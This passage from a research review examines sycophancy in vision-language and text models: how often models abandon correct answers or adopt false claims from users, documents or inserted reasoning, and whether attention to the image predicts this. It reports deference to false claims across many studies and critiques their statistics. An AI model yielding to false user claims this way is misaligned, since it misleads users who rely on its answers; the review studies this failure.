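As a remedy, Xu and colleagues use a prompt called VIPER to instruct the model to first extract the objective content and set the social pressure aside, then answer from the visual evidence. Both stages happen in one call, so the pressure text remains available to the model throughout. In Lai and Huang's procedure, by contrast, the model did not receive the false text in the first pass.

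The researchers tested VIPER on cases where a model had given in, and counted how often the model kept the correct answer with VIPER. The average was 40.6%, compared with 24.5% for a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. Random choice among four options would give 25%. On MedDR and LLaVA-Med, VIPER did worse than a prompt telling the model to act as a confident expert. On Gemma3-27B, VIPER reached 39.1%, while one of the simpler prompts reached 60.0%.

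The best result is doubtful because the reported figures conflict. In the main comparison, VIPER has 94.7% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but the breakdown by type of pressure gives an average of 18.8% for that model. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the two figures are 45.1% and 16.8%. The average across all 16 models in the breakdown is 33.3%, well below the published 40.6%.

VIPER lowered mean attention on social tokens from 0.076 to 0.052, and Xu and colleagues attribute its success to this drop. However, step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.054, and its results were no better than chance. All of these prompts add text, which dilutes attention on the existing text. The drop to about 0.05 may therefore mostly reflect the longer prompt.

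VIPER was weakest (17.7%) against the message that names a wrong option, the benchmark's closest equivalent to a false claim. Every question began with a correct answer, so a model that never changed its answer would have had a perfect score. The study didn't measure the correction rate, so part of VIPER's gain could come from a general tendency to keep its first answer.

### Attention to disagreement in text-only models

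Genadi and colleagues compared two groups of attention heads in Gemma 3 4B, the 32 whose outputs best indicated that the model was giving in to a user's doubt and the 32 whose outputs indicated it least. While the model wrote its second answer, the first group concentrated its attention on the end of the conversation, including the user's disagreement and the model's apology. The second group spread its attention more evenly.

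This resembles the rise in attention to social text in the medical study, and here an intervention supports the finding. Pushing the outputs of the revealing heads away from the sycophantic direction cut the share of correct answers abandoned from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma, and by more in Llama 3.2 3B, as described earlier. Some of Llama's improvement may not have depended on the direction, since pushing in a random direction also lowered its rate, from 51.7% to 42.7%. The intervention changed the heads' outputs but not their attention weights, so it shows that these heads affect the answer, but not that their attention to the disagreement causes the effect. Like the other studies, this one compared kinds of heads rather than comparing conversations in which the model gave in with those in which it kept its answer.

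Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used a better control. They gave three text-only models multiple-choice questions with and without a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". A third version had no opinion but swapped the labels of two options, so the model's answer changed from D to B because the option it chose had a new label. Any effect found only in the version with the opinion must come from the opinion and not from a change of answer.

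They then copied the last token's vector from the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time, to see where the original answer came back. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, copying began to undo the effect of the opinion around layer 12. In the run with swapped labels, copying had almost no effect before layer 17. So the opinion had reached the last token several layers before the model selected an answer. A few early heads carried the opinion, and disabling them removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on prompts without an opinion.

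If video models work similarly, the timing of the fall in attention to the video is a problem for REVEAL's explanation. The fall was largest in the last layer, by which point the model's answer may already be determined. The lower attention would then be a result of agreeing with the user. Nobody has run this test on the Qwen video models, and the smaller falls in their earlier layers could still affect the answer.

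Chen and colleagues also found that a bare "Are you sure?" works through a different set of attention heads, which suppress the original answer. This is a reason not to pool results from a false claim about a video with those from the medical messages, most of which name no alternative answer. Another text-only study, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), found that models often move towards an asserted answer whether or not the prompt presents it as the user's belief. Some of the shift in attention may therefore be an ordinary response to relevant information, with no social element.

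### Prompts of the same form

The medical study shows that attention to social text rises when a user challenges the model. REVEAL shows that attention to the video falls when a user makes a false claim, but it doesn't show where that attention goes. Testing whether falsehood contributes requires neutral and misleading prompts with the same form. Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, came closer to this by giving InternVL2-8B a chest X-ray with a written report in both conditions. The report either belonged to that X-ray or contradicted it, describing a normal chest when the image was abnormal or an abnormal chest when the image was normal. The model had to state whether the image supported the report.

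Attention to the image was slightly lower when the report didn't match it. A random mismatched pair had higher attention to the image than a random matched pair 43.8% of the time (AUROC 0.438, p = 0.033), where 50% would mean no difference. Eldagla and colleagues interpret this as the model suppressing visual information under conflict. However, the effect is weak and was measured in one model, and normal reports probably differ from abnormal ones in length and vocabulary as well as in truth. When Basavaraj and Chandel changed only the claimed answer in a document, the share of attention on the image changed by at most 0.013 on average and rose in three of four models. The large drops in REVEAL are therefore probably due more to the kind of prompt than to the claim being false.

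When InternVL2-8B could answer "inconclusive", it never reported a contradiction for a mismatched pair. Without that option, it reported one for 3.0% of the normal X-rays with an abnormal report, for none of the abnormal X-rays with a normal report, and for 1.3% of the matched pairs. Eldagla and colleagues didn't check whether the model could read the X-rays well enough to notice a contradiction. It also correctly rejected too few reports to compare its attention in those cases well with its attention when it made errors, so the lower attention can't be tied to its answers. That comparison was possible in REVEAL, where the instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 29.1% of the false claims, but the published attention curves average the rejected and accepted claims together. If attention to the video fell just as far for the rejected claims, the drop can't have determined the answer.

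## Whether low attention to the image predicts which false claims a model accepts

A model given a false claim in every prompt accepts some of the claims and resists others. If low attention to the image causes deference, the model should attend less to the image when it accepts a claim than when it resists one. Two large studies from November 2026 made this comparison. One found the expected difference in all four of its models, while the other found it clearly in only 3 of 12 tests.

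### False documents about 2,000 photographs

Basavaraj and Chandel asked four open models 2,000 questions about which object a photograph shows, what colour something in it is, or where one object is relative to another. Each question came with a short document, usually a photo caption. The document had an accurate version and a misleading version, which differed only in the answer.

They recorded how the last prompt token divided its attention between the image and the text that followed the image. The table shows how the image's share changed when the document was false. The AUROC column shows how well a low image share predicted that the model would follow the false document.

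| Model | Change in image share, all layers | Change, late layers | Followed the false document | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | +0.012 | +0.038 | 35% | 0.69 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.013 | +0.039 | 47% | 0.77 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | +0.006 | +0.011 | 62% | 0.71 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | −0.005 | −0.010 | 70% | 0.77 |

In three of the four models, attention from the last token to the image was slightly higher when the document was false, mostly in the last third of the layers. It fell only in the smallest model. Sethuraman and colleagues found that attention to a video fell when a user made a false claim, but their prompts differed in more than the claim. Still, in all four models here, a low share of attention to the image was associated with following the false document.

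### How attention can rise and still be low where the model defers

Let $S_i$ be the image share on item $i$ with the accurate document, and $\delta_i$ the change when the document becomes false. The share with the false document is then

$$S'_i=S_i+\delta_i .$$

The average shift is the mean of $\delta_i$, while the AUROC depends on how the items rank by $S'_i$. If $S_i$ varies much more between items than $\delta_i$ does, the ranking mostly reflects differences between the photographs and questions that existed before the document was changed.

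InternVL3's share of attention on the image rose by 0.012 on average. If it rose by that much on every item, the AUROC of 0.69 would come entirely from differences between items that existed already. But about the same average could come from a rise of 0.03 on the 65% of items where the model didn't follow the document and a fall of 0.02 on the other 35%. Only this second pattern fits the idea that a false claim makes the model defer to the document by drawing attention away from the image.

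The published figures don't settle which account is right. Attention to the image rose most in the two models that followed the document least, and fell only in the model that followed it most. That slightly favours the account in which attention moves in opposite directions on accepted and resisted items, but four models are too few to rely on. Calculating the AUROC from $S_i$ and $\delta_i$ separately would be a better test. If the share with the accurate document predicted deference just as well, the false claim's effect on attention would be irrelevant to the prediction.

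### What an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.77 is worth

We can convert an AUROC into a rate of correct warnings by assuming that the image shares in the two groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. If $d$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

An AUROC of 0.69 corresponds to $d=0.70$, and 0.77 to $d=1.04$. A warning triggered whenever the share is below the midpoint between the two means would correctly classify $\Phi(d/2)$ of each group, which is 64% for the lower AUROC and 70% for the higher one.

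For Qwen2-VL, such a warning would flag about 663 of the 948 items on which the model followed the false document and 316 of the other 1,052, so about two in three warnings would be right. For InternVL3, it would flag 445 of the 699 items on which the model followed the false document and 472 of the other 1,301, so more than half of the warnings would be false. The warning's overall accuracy for InternVL3 would be 64%, no better than the 65% from assuming that the model never follows a false document. A different threshold would help only slightly.

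A simpler check is to ask the question again without the document and withhold the answer if the two responses differ. Under false documents, this raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 44% to 82% on the 52% of questions it still answered. If we instead kept the half of the items with the highest image shares, the proportion that avoided the false claim would rise from 53% to about 72%. These measures differ slightly because an answer can avoid the false claim and still be wrong, but repeating the question seems to work better, and it doesn't require access to attention weights. However, when the document was right and the photograph was heavily blurred, the models were 95% to 97% accurate, but the check withheld about half of their answers.

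### Why low attention might predict deference without causing it

In Basavaraj and Chandel's tests, the models answered only 68% to 75% of items correctly without a document. On the rest, the model's reading of the image gave little basis for rejecting the document. If models also attend less to images they can't read well, low attention will predict which false claims they accept without being the cause. *DyCo-RL* (2026) also found that, in ordinary reasoning, models attend more to the image when their statements about it are correct.

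Poor image quality is a plausible cause of both low attention to the image and acceptance of false claims. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested images that contradict what a model expects to see, and found that blurring an image made the model rely on it less, whether the expectation was weak or strong. Degrading the object that contradicted the expectation could change the answer, but degrading an equal area elsewhere did not. These tests did not use false text, but object size could matter in the same way in Basavaraj and Chandel's test, since they set a minimum size, 4% of the picture, only for questions that ask what the object is.

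They also measured directly how strong the evidence from each source was. Let $a$ be the answer the image supports and $b$ the document's claim, and let $L=\ln\frac{P(b)}{P(a)}$ be the model's preference for the document's claim. They measured $L$ with the image only, the document only, both, and neither. A reasoner who treated the two sources as independent evidence would add them:

$$L_{\text{both}}-L_{\text{neither}}=(L_{\text{image}}-L_{\text{neither}})+(L_{\text{document}}-L_{\text{neither}}).$$

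This sum explained 35% to 56% of the variation in the models' preferences across sharp and blurred photographs combined. It used no attention weights, only how strongly a model favored the right answer from the image and how strongly it favored the document's claim from the document alone. The two LLaVA models gave the document 1.2 to 1.3 times as much weight as the image, Qwen2-VL gave the two nearly equal weight, and InternVL3 gave the document about two thirds as much weight as the image. Nobody has yet tested whether the image's share of attention improves on this prediction.

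The type of question is another possible confound. Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B gets object names directly from the image but gets spatial relations mainly through the question's tokens. If the models here do the same, their last token may attend less to the image on questions about relations. If those questions are also harder for them, attention and deference would be related even if neither influenced the other. Basavaraj and Chandel report one AUROC per model across all three question types, which doesn't show whether the relationship holds within each type.

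Some technical choices matter less. The AUROC uses attention averaged over all layers, but the shift was concentrated in the late ones, so a measure from selected layers might predict better. Visual sinks could distort the image's share of attention, but probably not in InternVL3-8B, where Zhang and colleagues found they receive only 2% of the attention within the image. The three larger models ran with parameters compressed to 4 bits, which can change attention weights. But the smallest model ran uncompressed and also had an AUROC of 0.77, so compression can't be the whole explanation.

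### Following the text or preferring a concept

A model that answers "dog" when the document says "dog" and the photograph shows a cat may be following the document, or it may simply favour "dog". To separate these possibilities, Basavaraj and Chandel matched 816 pairs of items. In one item of each pair, the image shows a cat and the document says "dog", and in the other, the image shows a dog and the document says "cat". A model that follows the text will change its answer with the document, while a model that favours one concept will give the same answer both times.

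| Model | Followed the text both times | Followed the image both times | Named the same concept both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 56% | 16% | 28% |

Each pair in the first column contains two answers that match the false document, and each pair in the last column contains one. So within these pairs, about half of the apparent text-following in InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL comes from pairs where the model named the same concept both times, compared with a third in LLaVA-1.6 and a fifth in the smallest model. The document may still have influenced some of the matching answers in those pairs, but a test with the conflict in only one direction would count all of them as deference.

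This also makes the AUROC harder to interpret. A model might pay little attention to the image when it follows the document, or when it falls back on a favoured answer regardless of the document. Calculating the AUROC separately for the two kinds of pair would show which of these is the case.

The deference also occurs beyond small open models. Gemini 3.8 Flash, tested on 500 of the items, answered 96.8% correctly with accurate documents and 60.2% with false ones. It repeated the false claim in 33.8% of its answers, about as often as InternVL3. Google doesn't release the model's attention weights, so nobody outside the company can check whether the image's share of attention was low in those answers.

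### Weaker evidence from accurate documents and conflicting sound

Accurate documents can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, compared such cases with cases where the answer stayed correct. They measured the image attention share from the last prompt token, and how sharply that attention was concentrated:

$$\text{sharpness}=1-\frac{-\sum_{j\in I}\hat a_j\ln \hat a_j}{\ln n_I},$$

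where $\hat a_j$ is image token $j$'s fraction of the attention on the image and $n_I$ is the number of image tokens. Sharpness is 1 if one image token gets all of that attention and 0 if they share it equally.

Adding a document lowered both measures. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, neither measure differed detectably between answers that stayed correct and answers that became wrong. Jung and Wang conclude that the model is effectively blind to the image in both cases and sometimes gets the answer right by copying from the document. The attention figures don't require that conclusion, because a model could lose the same amount of attention on every item and still see enough of the image on most of them. The documents were also accurate, so the wrong answers didn't come from accepting a false claim.

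Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026), in *C3PO*, found a modest link in models that process sound as well as images and text. They measured how evenly the middle layers spread attention across the three kinds of input, using the entropy

$$H=-\sum_m p_m\log_2 p_m ,$$

where $p_m$ is the share of attention on text, sound or images. When the sources contradicted each other, entropy was 0.43 standard deviations higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Under the normal approximation above, that is an AUROC of about 0.62. Text already gets most of the attention in these models, so higher entropy generally means more attention to sound and images.

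The benchmark also mixes tasks of very different difficulty. Ten models averaged 61.6% accuracy on conflicts where the material includes a spoken or written disclaimer, but 5.5% on conflicts where a confident voice names the wrong cause of a visible event. If models also spread their attention more evenly on the easier tasks, entropy will appear to predict success even if it predicts nothing within a single kind of task.

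### A false sentence in the model's own reasoning

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) studied ten open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They inserted a false sentence, such as "The walls of the bathroom are blue", at the start of that reasoning, where a model might be expected to catch it. They then let the model continue with the image still available. They used 1,000 items each about natural scenes, charts, and mathematics problems printed as images.

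They counted only items that a model answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one, which removes most cases where the model couldn't read the image. As a further control, they inserted a neutral sentence about examining the image carefully, and accuracy on these items stayed at 94% to 96%. With a false sentence, a model either recovers (answers correctly), adopts the false claim, or gives another answer.

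| Average over ten models | Natural scenes | Charts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from the false sentence | 49.8% | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Adopted the false claim | 46.0% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

Recovery on natural scenes ranged from 16.2% for ERNIE-4.5-VL to 84.0% for Gemma-4-26B. Uncertainty about the image doesn't explain the failures, because average recovery was 47.5% even among items that a model answered with more than 99% probability without misleading text.

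The models did much better when a written description replaced the image. On natural scenes, recovery averaged 86% with text and 50% with the image, for items each model could solve from either. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers prepared the text. In a subset of 500 descriptions, 110 had omitted the relevant fact, so the researchers added a clause stating it. The gap was 49 points on those items and still 31 points on the rest. On charts and mathematics, the overall gap was only about 9 points.

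### Moving the sentence to the user's prompt

Lyu and colleagues then moved the same false sentence from the model's reasoning to the end of the user's prompt. The table shows that the model recovered on a quarter of the natural-scene items.

| Model | False sentence in the reasoning | False sentence in the user's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 83.6% | 37.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.2% | 24.1% |
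| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.5% | 68.0% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 16.9% | 63.5% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 15.1% | 61.9% |
| Average of all ten models | 47.1% | 51.5% |

When the sentence came from the user, the average recovery rate hardly changed, but six models recovered more often and four less often. Gemma-4-26B checked its own reasoning best but was among the models that deferred most to the user. A model's tendency to trust its own earlier words is therefore a poor predictor of its sycophancy.

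The task also matters. Average recovery rose from 73.1% to 89.5% on charts and from 81.2% to 88.5% on mathematics when the sentence moved to the prompt. A false number in a chart or an equation contradicts figures printed in the image, while a wrong colour for a bathroom wall is plausible.

The researchers measured attention only when the sentence appeared in the model's reasoning. Their attention results therefore concern a model's reliance on its own words and may not hold for a user's claim.

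### Attention when the model recovers and when it doesn't

Lyu and colleagues compared attention in the two outcomes for four models on 750 items. They fed each recorded chain of reasoning back through the model and measured attention to image tokens in four middle layers, over up to 100 tokens after the false sentence.

| Image attention, recovered / adopted | Natural scenes | Charts | Mathematics |
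|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.066 / 0.049 | 0.115 / 0.117 | 0.153 / 0.144 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 0.081 / 0.086 | 0.114 / 0.119 | 0.115 / 0.112 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.066 / 0.069 | 0.117 / 0.116 | 0.134 / 0.103 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.055 / 0.041 | 0.090 / 0.079 | 0.113 / 0.108 |

The difference in image attention was statistically clear in three of the twelve comparisons: InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL on natural scenes, and GLM-4.1V on mathematics. In those three, image attention was 30% to 36% higher when the model recovered than when it adopted the false claim. Lyu and colleagues conclude that lost attention doesn't explain why models adopt false claims, because image attention during adoption was still at least 74% of its level during recovery.

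That conclusion is sound if "lost" means the model has stopped attending to the image. The other nine comparisons are weaker evidence that attention makes no difference. Qwen3-VL adopted only about 5% of the false claims in mathematics, so the comparison there probably rests on about a dozen failures. Its confidence interval ranges from 16% less attention to 24% more when the model recovers.

When true and false sentences from the same data are compared in the same position, average attention to the image was higher with the false sentence in seven of the twelve combinations of model and task, and lower in five. In Qwen3-VL on natural scenes, it was 0.037 with the true sentence and 0.049 with the false one. As with Basavaraj and Chandel's documents, false text didn't consistently draw attention away from the image.

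Lyu and colleagues also measured whether the models attended to the relevant object in 159 natural scenes with outlined objects. They compared attention per unit of area inside the object with that in the rest of the image. In InternVL3.5, the object received 3.1 times as much when the model recovered and 1.5 times as much when it adopted the claim. In MiMo-VL, the ratios were 3.8 and 3.9, so attention to the object distinguished the two outcomes only in InternVL3.5.

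Even where attention differs, the difference may result from the model starting to check the claim. A model that has begun to describe the actual colour of the wall will naturally attend to the wall. Immediately after the false sentence, the model's internal preference between the right and false answers barely predicted whether it would recover. The outcomes diverged only as the model went on writing.

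Explicit checking was rare. Two language models labelled 3,000 of the recorded chains, and by their counts, a model that ended with the false answer had noted the conflict with the image in only 2% to 7% of cases. More than half of the recoveries happened without any mention of the false sentence.

### The attempt to raise attention to the image

If low attention to the image caused models to accept false claims, raising it should help. Lyu and colleagues tested this in InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B by doubling the attention scores of image tokens in the middle layers, before the softmax. Recovery across all three tasks fell from 61.1% to 58.4% in InternVL3.5 and rose from 70.3% to 70.8% in MiMo-VL. SAVAA, which raises image scores by an amount that varies from step to step, also lowered recovery slightly in InternVL3.5 (to 58.6%) and raised it modestly in MiMo-VL (to 75.0%).

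The result for doubled scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because doubling the scores of image tokens would reduce attention to those with negative scores. A score of 3 becomes 6, which multiplies the token's exponentiated score by about 20, but a score of −1 becomes −2, which cuts it by 63%. The published results don't include how much attention the image received after the change, so we can't tell whether the method did what the researchers intended. Other researchers, including Jung and Wang, report gains from different ways of reweighting attention.

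A short written reminder worked better on natural scenes. Adding a sentence after the false claim, in which the model proposes to check the claim against the image, raised recovery in all ten models, by 2 to 15 points. Average attention to the image rose by 0.018 in InternVL3.5, which gained the most, and fell slightly in MiMo-VL and GLM-4.1V, which gained only 2 to 3 points. This link between attention and recovery disappears when the other tasks are included. On charts, for example, GLM-4.1V's attention to the image rose by 0.013 but its recovery fell by 3.6 points.

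Training helped most. After InternVL3.5 and MiMo-VL were fine-tuned on examples of reasoning that checks a false sentence against the image and corrects it, their recovery rates rose to 88.4% and 85.2%. The rates were 69.6% and 58.8% after training on the same items with true sentences.

### Attention to the false claim itself

A model might also defer to a claim because it attends strongly to the claim, regardless of how much it attends to the image. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) measured this in ten models, using prompts without images. The prompts have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even when X is false.

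On questions with a false X, they measured the last prompt token's attention to the words of the claim, averaged over heads and layers. It was higher on wrong answers than on right ones in all ten models, and the difference was statistically clear in nine. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it was 0.022 on wrong answers and 0.016 on right ones. Longer claims tend to receive more attention, so Nguyen and Salim also fitted

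$$\text{attention to the claim}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,(\text{wrong answer})+\beta_2\,(\text{number of claim tokens}).$$

"Wrong answer" is 1 if the model got the question wrong and 0 otherwise, so $\beta_1$ is the difference in attention between wrong and right answers for claims of the same length. This difference was positive in every model and clear in the same nine.

However, these wrong answers are close to the opposite of deference. The models often went wrong because they judged X false and therefore denied that the user believed it. More attention to a false claim went with rejecting it. In Genadi and colleagues' study, by contrast, the heads most closely linked to giving in focused on the user's disagreement. A rise in attention to a user's words therefore doesn't by itself suggest that the model will accept them.

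### Whether the two main studies conflict

Basavaraj and Chandel's results and Lyu and colleagues' results agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. We can roughly convert Lyu and colleagues' natural-scene figures into AUROCs, using the published confidence intervals and the approximate number of recovered and adopted items. The AUROC is about 0.7 for InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, which is within the range that Basavaraj and Chandel report, and slightly below 0.5 for MiMo-VL and GLM-4.1V. So low attention to the image predicts which false claims a model adopts moderately well in two of the four models and not at all in the other two.

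Two differences in design would tend to make the link stronger in Basavaraj and Chandel's study. They included items that the models couldn't answer from the image alone, which Lyu and colleagues left out, and they pooled different types of question. Pooling can matter a good deal, as the figures for InternVL3.5 show. The model gave the image less attention on natural scenes (0.057) than on charts (0.114) or mathematics (0.157), and it also recovered least often on natural scenes. Even if every item were given its task's average attention, pooling the three tasks would produce an AUROC of 0.62 for predicting which items the model fails to recover on. The question types in Basavaraj and Chandel's study are more alike than these tasks, so pooling probably has a smaller effect there.

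The studies also measure attention at different points. Basavaraj and Chandel used the last prompt token before a short answer, and Lyu and colleagues used tokens in the middle of a chain of reasoning. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, show why this matters by blocking access to image tokens at different stages in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, without any false text. When the model gave a short answer to a counting question, blocking access after it had processed the question caused no measurable loss of accuracy. When it reasoned first, blocking access at the start of the reasoning lowered accuracy, though the loss faded once the model had written a few dozen tokens.

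If the models in Basavaraj and Chandel's study work similarly, the last token's attention to the image may predict the answer without having much influence on it. Lyu and colleagues measured attention at a stage where direct access to the image is more likely to matter, yet it predicted the outcome less consistently. Osaka and colleagues also found that accurate text containing the needed facts made reasoning models much less dependent on direct access to the image. A false sentence may have a similar effect by supplying an answer that the model would otherwise have to get from the image.

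Larger differences in attention do seem to go with real differences in checking the image. Lyu and colleagues took their replay method from *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which let models reason about one image and then swapped in a similar one with a different answer. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 34.1% of the questions correctly when its reasoning continued with a statement that it would check the image again, and 85.4% when the user asked it to check. In the models whose attention the paper analysed, the user's request raised attention to the image substantially, while the model's own statement raised it only slightly. But a new request from the user changes much more than attention, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra attention produced the better answers.

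## Wrong answers given while the model attends to the image

Models sometimes attend less to the image when they accept a false claim than when they resist one. Low attention would be a more convincing explanation for this deference if models also attended less to the image when they answered ordinary questions wrongly. Studies of ordinary questions, which contain no false claim, have measured both how much attention the image gets and where in the image it falls. A model may give the image plenty of attention and still miss the object it needs to answer the question.

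### Image attention in the layer that produces the answer

Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, traced a wrong answer through the layers of LLaVA-1.5. They asked, "Is the cricket bat under the batter's body?" The right answer was no, but the model answered yes with a probability of 0.58. To see which answer was more probable at each layer, they converted the layer's vector for the last token into word probabilities, which the model normally does only after the last layer. "Yes" overtook "no" well before the last layer. The image attention share stayed high while this happened and peaked in the layer that produced the wrong answer.

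One case can show that a model makes an error while attending strongly to the image, but not how often this happens. The researchers tested this more broadly on MME-Hall, a set of yes-or-no questions about the presence, number, position and colour of objects. On questions the model got wrong, the layer with the highest image share favoured the right answer only 7.7% of the time. However, since the model's final answers to these questions were all wrong, any layer close to the output would usually favour the wrong answer, however much attention it gave the image. A fairer test would compare the image share on wrong answers with the share on right ones.

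Cao and colleagues found a more useful signal in how abruptly attention changes between neighbouring patches. For each image token, they add the weights of its four neighbours and subtract four times its own weight. The result is 0 where attention is even, but −0.40 for a token with a weight of 0.10 whose neighbours have none. Combining the results over the whole image measures how rough the layer's attention is. On the MME-Hall errors, the smoothest layer favoured the right answer 43% of the time. This is far above 7.7% but below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no at random, although a middle layer can also favour other words.

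They then used roughness to correct the model's output. If $z_{\text{last}}$, $z_{\text{rough}}$ and $z_{\text{smooth}}$ are the word scores from the last, roughest and smoothest layers, the corrected scores are

$$\tilde z=(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{last}}-\alpha\,z_{\text{rough}}+\beta\,z_{\text{smooth}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two corrections. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 50.0% to 40.6%. Choosing the layers by their image attention share instead lowered it only to 48.0%. The pattern of attention was therefore more useful than the amount, at least for this purpose. Roughness may partly reflect visual sinks, though, because an isolated token with a very large weight is exactly what the measure picks up, and LLaVA-1.5 has such tokens.

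### Attention during long reasoning

Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, tracked image attention in two sizes of Qwen3-VL-Thinking and in GLM-4.6V-Flash, all of which reason at length before answering. They took 300 questions from each of three test sets, and annotators drew boxes around the parts of each image that a model would need to answer. The researchers measured attention at five points in the reasoning and at the start and end of the answer. They used six layers per model, chosen because attention in those layers located the needed parts of the image well.

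Attention to the boxed evidence fell in all nine combinations of model and test set, by between just over half and 91%. Raghu and Pandev call this "evidence collapse". Their figures suggest that the loss is not specific to the evidence, although they argue that it is. In Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU-Pro, the share of attention on the image fell by 91%, from 0.099 to 0.009, and the share on the evidence fell by 90%, from 0.029 to 0.003. Both Qwen models gave the image much less attention as they reasoned, but the fraction of image attention that went to the evidence rose on average in every test set. The words a model generates dilute its attention to the image, but dilution alone could explain a 91% loss only if those words took 91% of all attention.

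Image attention declines whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can predict errors only if it is lower for wrong answers. The table converts the published differences in image attention over the course of the reasoning into approximate AUROCs, using the same normal approximation as before. An AUROC above 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to have less image attention.

| Model | HallusionBench | MMMU-Pro | MathVista |
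|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

On HallusionBench, which includes images altered to provoke errors, attention predicted mistakes moderately well, though each model made fewer than 40 of them. On MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with figures, attention predicted almost no mistakes. Models giving wrong answers attended to the image more at the start than those giving right answers, but about the same or slightly less by the end, so the differences largely cancelled out. Raghu and Pandev suggest that a model can safely stop attending to a figure once it has extracted what it needs and begun working with symbols.

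Response length is a possible confounder, because longer responses dilute attention to the image and are more often wrong. When the researchers included length in their statistical model, higher image attention was still associated with correct answers in 148 of 180 fits, so length is probably not the whole explanation. The analysis excludes responses that reached the length limit, which removed 125 of the 300 responses for Qwen3-VL-2B on MMMU-Pro.

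Raghu and Pandev then tested whether image attention could improve a monitor that withholds doubtful answers. The basic monitor used only the model's average uncertainty about its next word. They added a rule that also withheld the 5% of remaining answers with the least image attention, then relaxed the uncertainty threshold so that the monitor still let 90% of answers through. For GLM, the error rate among those answers fell by 1.9 percentage points on MMMU-Pro but rose by 1.9 points on MathVista. The rule helped in only 6 of 18 tests in which they fitted the monitor on one test set and applied it to another. Low image attention is therefore useful as a warning only if the monitor takes the type of task into account.

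### Attention on the evidence

A model may attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Seeing but Not Believing* with VisualCOT, a data set in which people have marked the region that contains the evidence for each answer. For every layer, they compared the attention on image tokens inside and outside the marked region. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image, layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention, and layers 16 to 26 concentrated on small regions that matched the evidence. In several model families, the deeper layers favoured the evidence even when the answer was wrong.

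Sometimes the model wrongly refused to answer although the evidence was there, and sometimes it gave only part of the answer. In another case it mentioned a "nano receiver" that wasn't in the image. Liu and colleagues think the model associated the phrase with the word "logitech" because the two often occur together in training text. They suggest that errors like these happen either because language habits override what the image shows or because the model fails to use information it has located, as language models sometimes do with documents.

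They describe the models as having perceived the evidence, but attention weights can't establish that. A head can attend to a token from the right region even if the vision encoder failed to capture the detail that matters, such as small print. Comparing attention inside and outside the region also doesn't show whether the models attended to the evidence as much when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly.

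A second experiment further supports their account. The researchers used attention from the best layers to highlight the evidence in the image, then gave the model the highlighted image. Accuracy rose in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. The highlighted regions therefore contained useful information that the models hadn't fully used, although highlighting also changes what the vision encoder receives. Before highlighting, the researchers had to smooth out isolated patches with more than ten times the attention of any neighbour. They attribute these patches to textures that resemble the evidence, but some could be visual sinks.

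### When attention to the right option predicts success

The best evidence that it matters where in the image a model attends comes from *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles such as mental rotation and paper folding. The answer options are drawn in the image, so the researchers could measure what fraction of image attention fell on the correct option while the model reasoned. Across 200 puzzles, this fraction correlated with success at 0.34. The correlation rose to 0.41 after they corrected for attention sinks (image tokens that attract attention for reasons unrelated to their content), as one would expect if sinks had obscured part of the link.

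Under the normal approximation, these correlations correspond to AUROCs of about 0.70 and 0.74, similar to the 0.69 to 0.77 in Basavaraj and Chandel's test of false documents.

| | Attention on the chosen option | Attention on the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (87) | 0.24 | 0.16 (average wrong option) |
| Wrong answers (113) | 0.18 | 0.17 (correct option) |

When the model answered wrongly, the option it chose barely stood out in its attention. This suggests that attention doesn't simply follow the model's choice, since a model that has settled on option B would go on to write about option B whether or not it was correct. The link between attention and accuracy may still come partly from pooling eight kinds of puzzle that differ in difficulty.

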